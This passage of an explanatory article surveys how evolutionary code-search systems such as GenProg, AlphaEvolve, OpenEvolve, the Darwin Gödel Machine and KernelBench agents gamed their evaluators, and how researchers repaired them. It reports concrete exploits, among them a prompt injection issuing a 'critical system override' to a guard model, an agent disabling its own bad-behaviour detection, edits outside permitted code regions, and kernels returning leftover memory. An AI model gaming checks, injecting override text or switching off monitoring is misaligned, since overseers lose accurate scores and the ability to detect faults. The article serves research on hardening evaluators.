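This made the cause hard to find, because most programs with perfect scores had presumably deleted nothing. It also stopped evolution from making progress, since selection cannot favour better programs when they all have the same score. A designer could prevent this by treating a missing file as a failed test and denying candidates permission to delete files.

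The third exploit evaded a limit on processor time, which the researchers had added to stop programs that ran indefinitely. GenProg produced programs that slept forever. Sleeping programs do no computation, so they never reached the limit. A limit on elapsed time would have stopped them.

The repairs suggested here are the obvious ones, but the researchers may have chosen others. Lehman and colleagues say only that changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviours eventually fixed the problem in all three cases. They do not say how many attempts this took.

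### How AlphaEvolve works

GenProg changes programs at random, while Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has a language model propose the changes. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop much like Eureka's, except that the candidates are programs for the task itself instead of reward functions. The user supplies a simple starting program, an evaluator and written advice. In each round, the language model sees some of the better programs found so far and writes modified versions, which the evaluator runs for a limited time and scores.

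The researchers tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, most of which ask for an object with some extreme property, such as the densest packing of a shape. It matched the best known results in most cases and improved on several. In eleven dimensions, for example, it found a way for 593 equal spheres to touch a central one without overlapping, one more than the previous record.

For most problems, the evolved program was itself a search procedure. It had perhaps 100 seconds to improve on the best object found so far, and it was scored on the best object it found. One call to the language model could therefore lead to a search through millions of objects. This is efficient, but a flaw that affects only one object in a million may then be enough for an exploit.

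Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the system exploited loopholes in the setup instead of finding genuine solutions. They mention loopholes that come from checking a condition at a limited number of points when the condition should hold everywhere, and from unreliable answers by cheap language models. They do not say how many of the 67 problems were affected.

### A positivity check with gaps

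Suppose that a problem requires a function f to be non-negative everywhere between 0 and 1, and that the evaluator checks only the eleven points 0, 0.1, 0.2, …, 1. Consider

f(x) = −sin²(10πx).

At each test point, 10πx is a whole multiple of π, so the sine is zero and f passes. (On a computer, rounding errors make some values slightly negative, so the check would need the usual small tolerance.) Between the test points, f is negative everywhere and falls as low as −1.

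If the aim is to find the function with the lowest average, no valid function can score below zero, but this one scores −0.5. Multiplying it by 1,000 gives −500, and the result still passes, so the score can be lowered without limit.

Adding test points at every multiple of 0.01 would catch this function at x = 0.05, where it equals −1, but −sin²(100πx) would pass. For any evenly spaced grid, a similar function passes.

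Random test points would catch both functions almost immediately, but they would be less effective against a function that is positive except for one narrow dip. If the dip has width 0.001, then 1,000 random points all miss it with probability 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, however deep the dip is. A search that tries many such functions will soon find one that passes by luck.

A better repair limits how fast the function can change. Suppose its slope is never steeper than L. Every point between 0 and 1 is within 0.05 of a test point, so f can fall by at most 0.05L between a test point and any point near it. If

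f ≥ 0.05L at all eleven test points,

then f is non-negative everywhere. The slope of −sin²(10πx) reaches 10π, or about 31.4, so it would have to be at least 1.57 at the test points, where it is actually zero. The disadvantage is that this check also rejects some valid functions, such as those that just touch zero.

The designer can also restrict the candidates, for example to functions f made of straight lines between the eleven test points. The lowest value of f must then occur at one of those points, so the original check is exact.

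### An integral and a curve of triangles

Georgiev and colleagues learned a similar lesson on the first problem they tried. It concerns how much a function overlaps with a shifted copy of itself. The aim is to find a function f that makes

(smallest value of ∫ f(x) f(x + t) dx for shifts t from 0 to 1) ÷ (∫ |f(x)| dx)²

as large as possible. Earlier mathematicians had shown that the largest possible value is between 0.37 and 0.411.

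AlphaEvolve could suggest any function, and the evaluator estimated the integrals numerically. The estimates used the function's values at a limited number of points, so they could be badly wrong for a function that varied wildly between them. AlphaEvolve always ended up with a highly irregular function that exploited this error and received an impossibly high score.

Georgiev and colleagues say that if they tried the problem again, they would allow only step functions with a fixed step width, which a computer can integrate exactly. They did not run this version, but the same restriction worked well on several related problems, where AlphaEvolve improved the previous bounds.

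They did repair the measure for a problem about networks. A network's edge density is the share of all pairs of points that are connected, and its triangle density is the share of all triples of points that are all connected to one another. The goal is to find the lowest possible triangle density at every edge density. Alexander Razborov had already worked out the answer, which is a curve, so the problem tested whether AlphaEvolve could rediscover it.

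AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 networks. The evaluator plotted each one as a point, joined neighbouring points with straight lines and measured the area under those lines. A smaller area meant a better score.

The trouble was that parts of the true curve bulge upwards, so a straight line between two points on it can pass below it. Two networks are enough to show this:

| Network | Edge density | Triangle density |
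|---|---|---|
| Two equal groups, connected only to each other | 1/2 | 0 |
| Three equal groups, connected only to one another | 2/3 | 2/9 |

Both networks have the fewest triangles possible for their edge density. Halfway between them, at an edge density of 7/12, the straight line gives a triangle density of 0.111, but by Razborov's formula every large network with that edge density has a triangle density of at least about 0.119. The evaluator therefore gave credit for networks that cannot exist. AlphaEvolve placed its points so that the lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible, and it scored better than the true optimum.

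The lowest possible triangle density never falls as the edge density rises, and it rises at most three times as fast. Each network therefore sets an upper limit on the true curve. This limit is a horizontal line to the left of the network's point and a line of slope 3 to its right. The evaluator's new measure was the area below all of these lines.

At an edge density of 7/12, the first network in the table gives a limit of 0 + 3 × 1/12 = 0.25 and the second gives 0.222. Even the lower limit is well above the true value, so AlphaEvolve gets no false credit. To reduce the limit, it has to supply a real network with an edge density near 7/12. With this measure, AlphaEvolve converged on the correct curve.

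This repair worked the first time, probably because a proof supported it. The upper limits are valid for any set of networks, including sets nobody thought of when designing the measure. For both problems, Georgiev and colleagues could also tell something was wrong because the scores were better than is mathematically possible. On an open problem without a known limit, a false record could be mistaken for a discovery.

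### Evaluators that contain language models

In two further experiments, Georgiev and colleagues let the evolved programs send questions to language models. In one, a game, the programs had to guess a hidden mathematical function. A program earned 1,000 units for each correct guess. It lost one unit each time it looked up the function's value at a point, and ten each time it sent a simple question to a language model that had access to the answer. Scoring a single program took hundreds of these questions, so the researchers had to use a very cheap model.

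They told this model never to reveal the function. But when a program phrased its question in a certain way, the model sometimes began its reply by restating the problem, as in "Deciding whether the function 1/(x+6) is periodic or not is straightforward". Soon the best programs were the ones that got the model to reveal the function fastest.

The researchers then allowed the model to answer only "yes" or "no" and counted any other reply as "yes". This stopped the model from giving away the formula, but many of its answers were wrong, especially for complicated functions. The evolved program did better than programs that could not ask questions, though it was less reliable than the researchers had hoped.

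The other experiment used a logic puzzle with three doors that hide $0, $100 and $110. Each door has a guard. One always tells the truth, one always lies, and the third tells the truth only about the prize behind one particular door. The player may ask two yes-or-no questions before choosing a door. Cheap language models played the guards, and a program's score was its average winnings over all 36 arrangements of guards and prizes.

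Within minutes, AlphaEvolve found a strategy that should win $110 every time. It won only $83 on average, because the models playing the guards could not reliably follow questions of the form "if I asked you whether…, would you say yes?". Rewording the questions raised the score to $94. Later strategies manipulated the guards instead of solving the puzzle. The last one announced a "critical system override" and ordered the guard to answer truthfully, which won $110 every time.

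The measure therefore scored a correct solution at $83 and an exploit at $110. The exploit was also more deliberate than GenProg's empty list, because AlphaEvolve's language model had proposed attacking the simulation with "prompt injection", meaning text that overrides another model's instructions. Georgiev and colleagues do not report a repair. Replacing the guards with a few lines of ordinary code would make the answers exact, but programs would then have to ask their questions in a fixed format.

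### Loopholes that a critic missed

Mathematicians outside Google DeepMind have had similar experiences. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-month study of eleven mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments on their own research problems.

The software helped users write an evaluator and test it before starting a long run. A second language model, the critique agent, then looked for known types of loophole. Bäuerle and colleagues say it was effective at finding common loopholes, but that new ones still often appeared once evolution had begun. One user said that "it takes a lot of effort to close the loopholes". Another often found that when an experiment seemed to be going well, "it was cheating".

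In one case, AlphaEvolve created a new type of list with its own definition of length. These programs are written in Python, where an object can specify what the standard length function returns for it, so the function can return 1,000 for a list of three items. AlphaEvolve cannot edit the evaluator, but a candidate program can use this feature to control the result of one of the evaluator's checks. An evaluator can avoid this by accepting results only as plain text and converting them into a list itself.

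The critic would understandably miss something like this, because it worked from a description of exploits that the AlphaEvolve team had already seen. The users themselves started with a short run, watched how the scores developed, then stopped it and started again with a changed evaluator. They committed to runs lasting days only after several rounds. Bäuerle and colleagues do not count how many experiments had loopholes or compare users with and without the critic, so the study shows that the problem persisted but not how much the critic helped.

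*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (Bérczi, 2026) describes one such project in more detail. A singularity is a point where a shape is not smooth, such as where a curve crosses itself. Mathematicians remove singularities through a series of steps called blow-ups. To prove that the process ends, they look for a ranking function, a measure of complexity that keeps decreasing. For an important class of shapes, nobody had found one that works in general. Bérczi used AlphaEvolve to look for candidates in a simplified version of the problem.

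In the first few runs, the evolved functions exploited information about how much time had passed, such as the number of certain surfaces the blow-ups had created so far. If this number goes up at every step, a function that returns its negative goes down at every step, whatever happens to the singularity. Bérczi restricted the functions to a fixed set of measurements of the current state and added a test that the same input always gives the same output.

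After this and other changes, AlphaEvolve found a function with no violations on all 71 test singularities. The function suggested a more general conjecture, but Bérczi found a counterexample. He added counterexamples and other difficult cases to the test set, bringing it to 100. A new run produced a function with no violations on the expanded set.

The two repairs dealt with different problems. The early functions were exploits because they tracked time instead of the singularity. The later function met the evaluator's requirements, but 71 cases were too few to support the conjecture. A hundred cases do not prove a general rule either, and Bérczi presents the new results as conjectures.

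### A cache policy that kept everything

Poudel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution*, report the scores before and after a repair. When a language model reads a prompt, it stores data about every token (a word or part of a word) in a key-value cache. For long prompts, this cache can take up more memory than the model itself. Poudel and colleagues used OpenEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, to search for a rule that would discard most of the tokens but leave the model able to answer questions about the text.

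Poudel and colleagues ran four experiments from the same starting program, and in two of them the best program scored 95.6 on a test of long prompts. The programs were supposed to discard 88 percent of the tokens, but the model scored only slightly higher, 95.7, with all of its tokens. The researchers were suspicious of the small difference, so they checked which tokens the two programs had kept and found that both had kept all of them.

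The cause was five characters that the language model had left out of the code. To keep the best k tokens, the original program moved them to the end of the list, then used [-k:] to drop everything before them. Without [-k:], the new program returned the entire list in a different order. The evaluator measured how well the model answered but never checked how many tokens the program had kept.

Poudel and colleagues added a check that the number of tokens matched the limit. This would have rejected both programs, so the team also restored the missing instruction to see how well the programs otherwise worked. Their scores, which had been nearly perfect, fell to 68.2 and 27.0. An existing method, ChunkKV, scored 69.2 under the same conditions, and the best rule the team had evolved in another experiment scored 84.6.

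A later, longer run failed in a similar way. This time only the code that rated the tokens was supposed to change, and comments in the program marked the editable part. The code that selected the tokens was outside it. After 1,073 rounds, the best program scored 90.7 while discarding 83 percent of the tokens. By round 1,264, a new program led with 95.6. In that program, the language model had rewritten the selection code and left out the same five characters.

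The markers had never prevented such a change. OpenEvolve's standard instructions to the language model did not mention them, and the software that applied the edits did not reject edits outside the permitted area. Poudel and colleagues say that the evaluator did not enforce the length limit in either case, so the second failure was not a way around the new length check.

| Experiment | Share to discard | Score of the exploit | What Poudel and colleagues did | Score afterwards |
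|---|---|---|---|---|
| First short run | 88% | 95.6 | Restored the instruction | 68.2 |
| Second short run | 88% | 95.6 | Restored the instruction | 27.0 |
| Long run, round 1,264 | 83% | 95.6 | Reported the program from round 1,073 instead | 90.7 |

The last score belongs to a different program, so it does not show how good the program from round 1,264 would have been with the instruction restored. The long run also shows that an exploit can waste more than the time needed to find it, because the search dropped a good solution, the program from round 1,073, in favour of one that did nothing useful.

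The evaluator now checks the number of tokens at every stage and marks a result as invalid if the number is wrong, instead of giving it a low score. Poudel and colleagues also propose rejecting any edit outside the markers, which would take about ten lines of code, and telling the language model about the rule. They expect more capable models to be more likely to respect a boundary that the software does not enforce. They may be right, but more capable models might also find subtler exploits, and users in the study by Bäuerle and colleagues found that exploits written by language models could be hard to foresee.

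### An agent that disabled its own monitoring

The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system, lets a coding agent edit its own code. The agent is a language model with tools for writing and running programs. The system tests each modified version and uses the promising ones as starting points for further changes. In one experiment, the score depended on code that detected a particular kind of bad behaviour, and an evolved agent raised its score by disabling the detection.

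As with GenProg's deleted files, the evaluator stopped finding faults that were still there. A stricter scoring formula would not have helped, because it would have lacked the same information. The detection has to run somewhere the agent cannot change it, and the evaluator should treat a missing report as a failure. The same precautions matter for evolved GPU kernels, which are small graphics-chip programs that must be both fast and correct.

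## GPU kernels and a benchmark repaired many times

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does thousands of simple calculations at once, which makes it the standard hardware for neural networks. A GPU kernel is the program the chip runs for one operation, such as multiplying two matrices (tables of numbers). Most programmers never write kernels themselves and instead use a library such as PyTorch, which supplies a general-purpose kernel for each common operation.

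A specialist can often write a faster kernel for a particular job, usually in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform. Suppose a program doubles every number in a large table and then replaces the negative ones with zero. Two separate kernels would read the table from memory, write the doubled version back, read it again and write the result. A single kernel that does both steps reads the table once and writes it once. If moving data takes nearly all the time, the single kernel is about twice as fast.

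Few people can write fast GPU kernels, so several groups have used language models to search for them automatically. Researchers have repeatedly had to repair a widely used benchmark for this task, even though scoring kernels on correctness and speed looks simple.

### How KernelBench scores a kernel

KernelBench, which comes from researchers at Stanford, contains 250 tasks. *CudaForge* (2025) describes them as 100 basic operations, 100 short sequences of operations and 50 complete neural networks. Each task includes a reference solution written in PyTorch. The evaluator works roughly as follows:

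1. It compiles the candidate kernel.
2. It generates random inputs and runs both the reference and the candidate on them.
3. It compares the two outputs, which must agree within a small tolerance.
4. It times both and calculates

speedup = reference time ÷ candidate time.

If the reference takes 2 milliseconds and the candidate takes 1, the speedup is 2. A candidate with the wrong output fails, however fast it is.

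The goal is to write a GPU kernel that works and saves time in real use. The score is based on a few runs on one machine, where the candidate kernel may share the evaluator's memory, clock and software. The candidate can therefore affect the program that scores it, as with GenProg and AlphaEvolve.

### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI released a system that evolved kernels for all 250 tasks. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes how language models first translated each PyTorch operation into CUDA and then tried to speed it up. In each round, the models received up to five earlier kernels that had passed the correctness check, sorted from slowest to fastest, and generated new ones. An archive of successful kernels also supplied examples for other tasks.

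The paper reported kernels at least as fast as PyTorch's on 186 of the 250 tasks, with a median speedup of 1.52x on those tasks. It reported speedups of 50x or more for a few operations, including multiplication by a diagonal matrix. Sakana AI also published more than 17,000 kernels that it described as verified.

A 50-fold speedup can come from a legitimate shortcut. For example, a diagonal matrix has zeros everywhere except on its diagonal. If it has 4,096 rows, multiplying it by another matrix of the same size in the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications. A kernel that scales each row of the other matrix directly needs about 17 million and gives the right answer for every input.

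Other results were not real. Outside programmers ran the published kernels and found that some of the apparently fastest ones did not do the calculation. Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, list a Sakana AI kernel for multiplying triangular matrices as an example of an exploit that reuses memory:

1. The reference solution runs and leaves the correct answer in a block of memory.
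2. The block becomes free for reuse, but nothing erases the numbers in it.
3. The candidate requests space for its own output and receives the same block.
4. The candidate returns the block unchanged, and the evaluator finds the correct answer there.

The kernel passes the correctness check and takes almost no time. Sakana AI acknowledged within days that its system had found a way around the check. The company said it had made the evaluator stricter and would revise the paper and its results.

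The search method may have helped the exploit spread. A kernel that does nothing is faster than any kernel that does the required computation, so once it passes the correctness check, it becomes the best example to show the language models.

One repair is to run the candidate before the reference, so that no correct answer is in memory yet, but this order allows another exploit that Zhong and colleagues list. The candidate overwrites the inputs, and the reference then solves the altered problem. If the candidate writes zeros, for example, both outputs are zero and therefore match. A safer evaluator gives each program its own copy of the inputs and fills unused memory with meaningless values before the candidate starts.

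### The repairs in KernelBench v0.1

*KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes a revision of the benchmark that changed the tasks as well as the evaluator. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had found problems with 43 of the tasks. In some, the correct outputs were so close to zero that a kernel could pass by returning zeros. This would happen, for example, if every correct output were between −0.005 and 0.005 and the tolerance were 0.01.

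Other tasks had the same answer whatever the input. One took an average that reduced a list to a single number, then applied softmax, which turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. The softmax of a single number is always 1, so a kernel that returns 1 without calculating anything is correct for every input, and the fault lay in the task. The lab replaced such tasks only when it could not repair them by rearranging or adjusting them.

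Many tasks were also too small. Starting a kernel takes a short, roughly fixed time, and dozens of tasks finished within microseconds. The lab enlarged one of the simplest, which replaces negative numbers with zero, so that it took 6.97 milliseconds instead of 0.013. If starting the kernel took 0.010 of the original 0.013 milliseconds, a kernel that halved the remaining time would have had a speedup of only 1.13 on the original task, compared with almost exactly 2 on the enlarged one.

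This change made the score more accurate without being aimed at any exploit. Another addition was a check against the physical limits of the chip. The lab's example is the multiplication of two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on an NVIDIA H100. The calculation requires about 137 billion arithmetic operations, and the chip can do at most about 990 trillion per second, so

shortest possible time ≈ 137 billion ÷ 990 trillion per second ≈ 0.138 milliseconds.

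The arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds and moving the data takes at least 0.029, so the lower limit on the run time is 0.138 milliseconds. A kernel that appears to finish sooner cannot be doing the full multiplication.

The check doesn't depend on knowing how an exploit works, so it can catch exploits that a list of forbidden tricks would miss. But it catches only those that make a kernel appear impossibly fast. If the reference takes 2 milliseconds, a kernel with a false tenfold speedup appears to finish in 0.2 milliseconds, which is within the limit. The limit also has to reflect the least work that the task requires. If a matrix is diagonal, a limit based on the full multiplication could flag a kernel that legitimately skips the zeros.

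The lab also added a wider range of random inputs, although the tasks still use the old kind by default. It does not present v0.1 as a final repair. It reports that when it patches known exploits, "new ones emerge, often even harder to detect", and it recommends that people inspect any kernel with a high score.

### Sakana AI's second benchmark

Seven months after the first release, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reported that a newer version of Sakana AI's system achieved an average speedup of 3.13 on KernelBench's 200 simpler tasks. Excluding the tasks with known faults reduced the average to 1.49.

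Some of the false speedups were between 50 and 120. A single false speedup of 100 raises the average over 200 tasks by about 0.5, so a handful could account for the whole difference. But the figure of 1.49 leaves out the excluded tasks, so it does not show what speedups legitimate kernels would have achieved on them.

Lange and colleagues then built a new benchmark, robust-kbench. KernelBench tested each kernel with only one input configuration, so a kernel could pass even if it worked only for inputs of one size. The new evaluator varies the sizes and starting values and measures running time in several ways. It also tests the backward pass, which works out how to adjust a network's weights during training. KernelBench tested only the forward pass, which calculates the network's output. On the new tasks, the system's kernels reached speedups of up to 2.5 times in the forward pass and smaller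 speedups in the backward pass.

Language models also screened the kernels before the tests on a GPU. Three specialised checkers looked for compilation, memory and numerical errors, and were right 82, 80 and 73 percent of the time, respectively, on balanced sets of 30 kernels. That would be too unreliable to decide whether a kernel was correct, but kernels that passed the screening still had to pass the GPU tests. A checker's mistake could lose a good kernel or waste time testing a bad one.

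Sakana AI's first archive was still useful after filtering. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compared a new system with it on 59 tasks. For each task, reviewers started with the fastest kernel marked correct. If it gamed the evaluator or merely called PyTorch, they moved on to the next fastest. They did not run the kernels, so the comparison depends on how well they could recognise an exploit from the code.

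### Faster alone but not in training

A kernel can pass a careful test and still be useless in a real program. To measure how often this happens, researchers at the company Weco AI scored kernels in two places. They presented the study, *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, at a workshop of the ICLR 2026 machine learning conference. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) reprints it in full.

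The agents worked on 43 KernelBench tasks. At each of 100 steps, an agent edited a kernel and saw the kernel's speedup when run alone, which was the proxy. The researchers separately put the kernel into a program that trained a complete neural network and measured whether training became faster. They counted a result as reward hacking if the kernel was faster alone but training was no faster, or if it failed in training.

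They also used ten problems from ALE-Bench, a collection of programming contests on tasks such as scheduling and packing. On these problems, the agents saw their scores on a few test cases, and the researchers checked the programs on the full set.

Across three language models and five versions of the agent, 73.8 percent of the kernel results and 46.8 percent of the contest results improved on the proxy without a real gain. Without any countermeasure, the rate on the kernel tasks ranged from 70.5 to 84.0 percent across the three models.

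These figures probably overstate specification gaming in the ordinary sense. If an operation takes 5 percent of training time and a legitimate kernel makes it twice as fast, training becomes only about 2.6 percent faster, a difference that random variation in timing could hide. The study would count that kernel as reward hacking. It would also count a contest program that happens to suit the visible test cases. The rates are better evidence that the visible score predicted real performance poorly than that the agents found an exploit three times out of four. But some edits were clear exploits, such as switching off calculations that training needs.

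The gap grew as the agents took more steps. The share of kernel tasks with a gain on the proxy exceeded the share with a real gain by 26.4 percentage points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the early steps find most of the legitimate improvements and that later search increasingly selects exploits. But after 10 steps, the agents may not have found any faster kernel for many tasks. A task without a gain on the proxy cannot count as reward hacking, so this could be a simpler explanation for part of the growth.

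In later experiments with larger software projects, Zhao and colleagues found that the typical gap grew with longer search under two search strategies. It stayed fairly flat under a third, which always returned to the best version so far.

The workshop study also tested a way to reduce reward hacking without changing the score. At certain points, the agent reviewed its earlier steps and judged whether it was exploiting the benchmark. The table gives the resulting rates.

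| When the agent reviewed its work | Kernel tasks | Contest tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each new best score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

A real benefit from reviews would be unlikely to appear at 15 percent but not at 10 or 20, so chance may explain much of the pattern. On the contest tasks, the most targeted version had the worst result. The review left the old measure in place, and the search still favoured whatever scored highest on it.

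### An attacker, a fixer and a solver

Researchers usually repair an evaluator after somebody notices an exploit. Zhong and colleagues automated the cycle, which makes their experiment a direct test of repeated redefinition. It works as follows:

1. A language model, the attacker, tries to get a high score without doing the task. It has up to three attempts.
2. If it succeeds, another model, the fixer, studies the exploit and edits the evaluator to block it.
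3. A solver submits an honest solution. If the edited evaluator rejects it, the system discards the edit, and the fixer tries again.
4. The next round begins with the edited evaluator. The loop ends when all three attacks fail or the allotted rounds run out.

Access to the evaluator's code helped the attacker find exploits that were hard to guess. One exploit slowed down the reference, and the evaluator reported a speedup of 93,862 because it divides the reference's running time by the candidate's. None of the 49 attacks made without access to the code used this method.

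Zhong and colleagues ran the loop on KernelBench's 100 basic tasks, which share checking code, so a fixer could add its repair to a common pool for the others to use. The final evaluator for the first task contained contributions from 13 other tasks and none from its own. Among other things, it ran the reference and the candidate as separate processes, protected the timing functions and made the random inputs harder to predict.

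Gemini 3 Flash, a fairly weak model, both attacked the evaluators and repaired them. Zhong and colleagues then tested the repaired evaluators against two stronger models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. For some attacks, the model received a hint describing one of 15 exploits that others had already published. Gemini 3.1 Pro made 133 attacks with a hint, and each of the two models made 49 without one. An attack succeeded if the evaluator accepted the kernel and reported a speedup of at least 12x.

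The researchers saved all these kernels, along with about 50 legitimate ones from each model, and scored the same kernels with each round's evaluator. Any difference in scores between rounds therefore comes from the evaluator.

### Repairs that blocked honest kernels

To save time on KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues used the reference solution as the solver. The task instructions recommend the standard PyTorch tool for compiling a custom kernel, but the reference never uses it, so the reference still passed after the fixers blocked that tool along with the exploits.

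After the loop ended, Zhong and colleagues showed the fixer the final evaluator and an honest kernel that the evaluator had rejected, and asked for the smallest change that would let the kernel pass. The fixer relaxed two checks, and the researchers made the same change to the evaluators from earlier rounds. In the table, "raw" evaluators are as the loop left them, and "relaxed" evaluators include this change.

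| Evaluator | Gemini attacks with a hint | Gemini attacks without a hint | Honest Gemini kernels accepted | Claude attacks without a hint | Honest Claude kernels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 76% | 98% | 61% | 90% |
| Round 2, relaxed | 17% | 2% | 98% | 2% | 90% |
| Round 5, raw | 5% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Round 5, relaxed | 41% | 61% | 98% | 2% | 92% |
| Round 8, raw | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
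| Round 8, relaxed | 0% | 0% | 98% | 0% | 92% |
| Round 11, raw | 0% | 0% | 94% | 0% | 22% |
| Round 11, relaxed | 0% | 0% | 98% | 0% | 92% |
| Round 13, raw | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Round 13, relaxed | 0% | 0% | 98% | 0% | 92% |

The raw evaluator from round 5 rejected every honest kernel and accepted a few of the attacks with a hint. None of Gemini's attacks without a hint succeeded, so judging the evaluator by those alone would miss both faults.

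Relaxing the two checks restored the honest kernels, but it also let 61 percent of Gemini's attacks without a hint succeed, about 30 of the 49, compared with one in round 2. The success rate of Claude's attacks stayed at 2 percent.

Zhong and colleagues do not explain the difference, but it probably arose because the evaluator in round 5 relied mainly on the two checks to block attacks. Attackers also need to compile their kernels, so banning the usual tool stops many exploits even if the evaluator can't detect them. The relaxation was designed for the final evaluator, which had other protections. From round 8 on, removing the same two checks let no attack through.

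Round 11, in which tasks exchanged repairs and there was no attack, came close to solving the problem within the loop. After importing the other tasks' repairs, the fixer happened to test an honest kernel that used the compiling tool, saw it fail and narrowed the check responsible. The evaluator then accepted 94 percent of Gemini's honest kernels but only 22 percent of Claude's, because Claude tended to use a maths library in a way that the other check broke. In the next two rounds, the fixer again imported the broad version of the check from tasks that had not run this test, and acceptance fell back to zero.

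### How strong the final evaluator is

The final relaxed evaluator is a large improvement on the original. It stopped every attack in the test, including exploits by models stronger than the one that built it, and lost no honest kernels overall.

None of the 49 attacks succeeded, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 6 percent. If each evolved kernel had even a 1 percent chance of containing a working exploit, a search through 1,000 of them would find about ten. The attackers in the test also got no feedback from the evaluator, whereas an evolutionary search receives a score after every attempt. A false speedup of 5 would have counted as a failed attack because the threshold was 12.

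The attacker inside the loop, which could read the code, kept finding new exploits until the experiment ended. When Zhong and colleagues denied the attacker access to the code and did not let tasks share repairs, the loop stopped too early. The attacker stopped finding new exploits after two rounds and the system classified the evaluator as robust, but Claude's attacks succeeded against it exactly as often as against the original.

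*We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard* describes three live kernel contests in which the evaluator's code was public. The organisers added fixed rules, a check against physical limits and a language model that looked for exploits. They turned the model's reliable findings into new rules. The share of hacked submissions fell from 3.45 to 0.37 percent. Participants may have stopped trying to cheat once they knew about the checks, which would also be a success, but the second figure would not include exploits that nobody detected.

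Mathematical proof could replace part of the testing. A talk at PLDI (2026), a conference on programming languages, presented formally verified kernels, written almost entirely by AI agents, for all 100 of KernelBench's basic tasks. A proof covers every input that its specification allows, so a kernel cannot pass by returning an old answer left in memory. Someone still has to write the right specification and measure speed.

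### Weaker results on Terminal Bench

Zhong and colleagues also ran their loop on 77 tasks from Terminal Bench, in which an agent carries out jobs on a computer by typing commands. This time the solver was a language model.

| | Original evaluators | Repaired evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks with a hint | 50% | 39% |
| Attacks without a hint | 39% | 17% |
| Honest solutions accepted | 76% | 65% |

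The repairs more than halved the success of attacks without a hint but had much less effect on exploits that people had already described. One reason is that these tasks have less in common than the kernel tasks. A repair to the shared checking code does not stop an exploit that uses a weakness in one particular task.

The honest solver also succeeded about one seventh less often. In one task, an agent had to correct a faulty program for logistic regression, a standard statistical method. The fixer added a test that compared the program's calculations with a reference. The test blocked attackers who merely reported success, but also rejected honest programs that solved the problem with a slightly different formula.

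Some repairs made matters worse. In one version of the experiment, the fixers shared their repairs but the attacker could not read the evaluator's code. Attacks with a hint succeeded 51 percent of the time, compared with 43 percent before any repairs. (Both figures exclude solutions that another model judged legitimate.) Zhong and colleagues think the fixers added code that the known exploits could use, while leaving the original weakness open.

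At least one task could not be repaired by changing the checks. It required the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, so that nobody could recover the contents. Ordinary deletion left the same visible result in the isolated environment where the evaluator ran, so the designers would have had to change the environment to distinguish the two.

### A lineage in which gaming declined

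*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a case in which gaming fell as optimisation increased. Its system, AIDE², repeatedly rewrites the code of a research agent, including how the agent searches and what it remembers, while the underlying language model stays the same. Over eight days the system proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven.

They then tested three agents from this lineage on kernel tasks not used in the selection. As in the earlier Weco AI study, each agent optimised kernels that ran alone, and the researchers then ran those kernels inside programs that trained neural networks. They counted a kernel as reward hacking if it was more than 2 percent faster alone but crashed in training or lost more than half of its speedup there.

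| Agent | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Starting agent | 55% |
| Agent accepted at step 47 | 39% |
| Agent accepted at step 85 | 32% |
| Agent developed by people over two years | 39% |

The percentages are based on 38 combinations of a kernel and a training program, so the fall from 55 to 32 percent is from 21 cases to 12. The last agent beat the one developed by people by only about three cases. Some combinations may share a kernel, which would make them weaker evidence than 38 independent tests. The overall decline is probably more than chance, but the last step, from 39 to 32 percent, could easily be noise.

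The selection method is a plausible explanation. An agent saw one score while it worked on a task, but AIDE² accepted or rejected the agent using another score, calculated on data the agent never saw. AIDE² would therefore tend to reject an agent whose solutions looked good only on the visible score. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current best agent on the visible score, so a system that selected on that score might have accepted them.

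Srikanth and colleagues say the system never explicitly optimised for the decline. This is true of the kernel tasks, but selection on hidden scores already favoured solutions that worked beyond the visible tests. The workshop study selected kernels on the visible score, and the gap grew with more steps.

It is not known which rewrites caused the decline. The final agent's prompts included a reminder that hidden data would decide the score and that robust solutions were preferable, which may have helped. A new rule meant to avoid lucky high scores probably did not help, because it never changed which solution the agent chose. The agent had also repaired a faulty scoring script that crashed on every test case whenever one failed, although it might have tried to exploit the fault.

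The rate could also fall if an agent found fewer kernels that were faster alone, because only those could count as reward hacking. Srikanth and colleagues do not report how many such kernels each agent found. The agents also had only 20 steps per kernel, so the result does not show whether the later agents would still game less often after 100 steps.

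## One task under several objectives: the experiments

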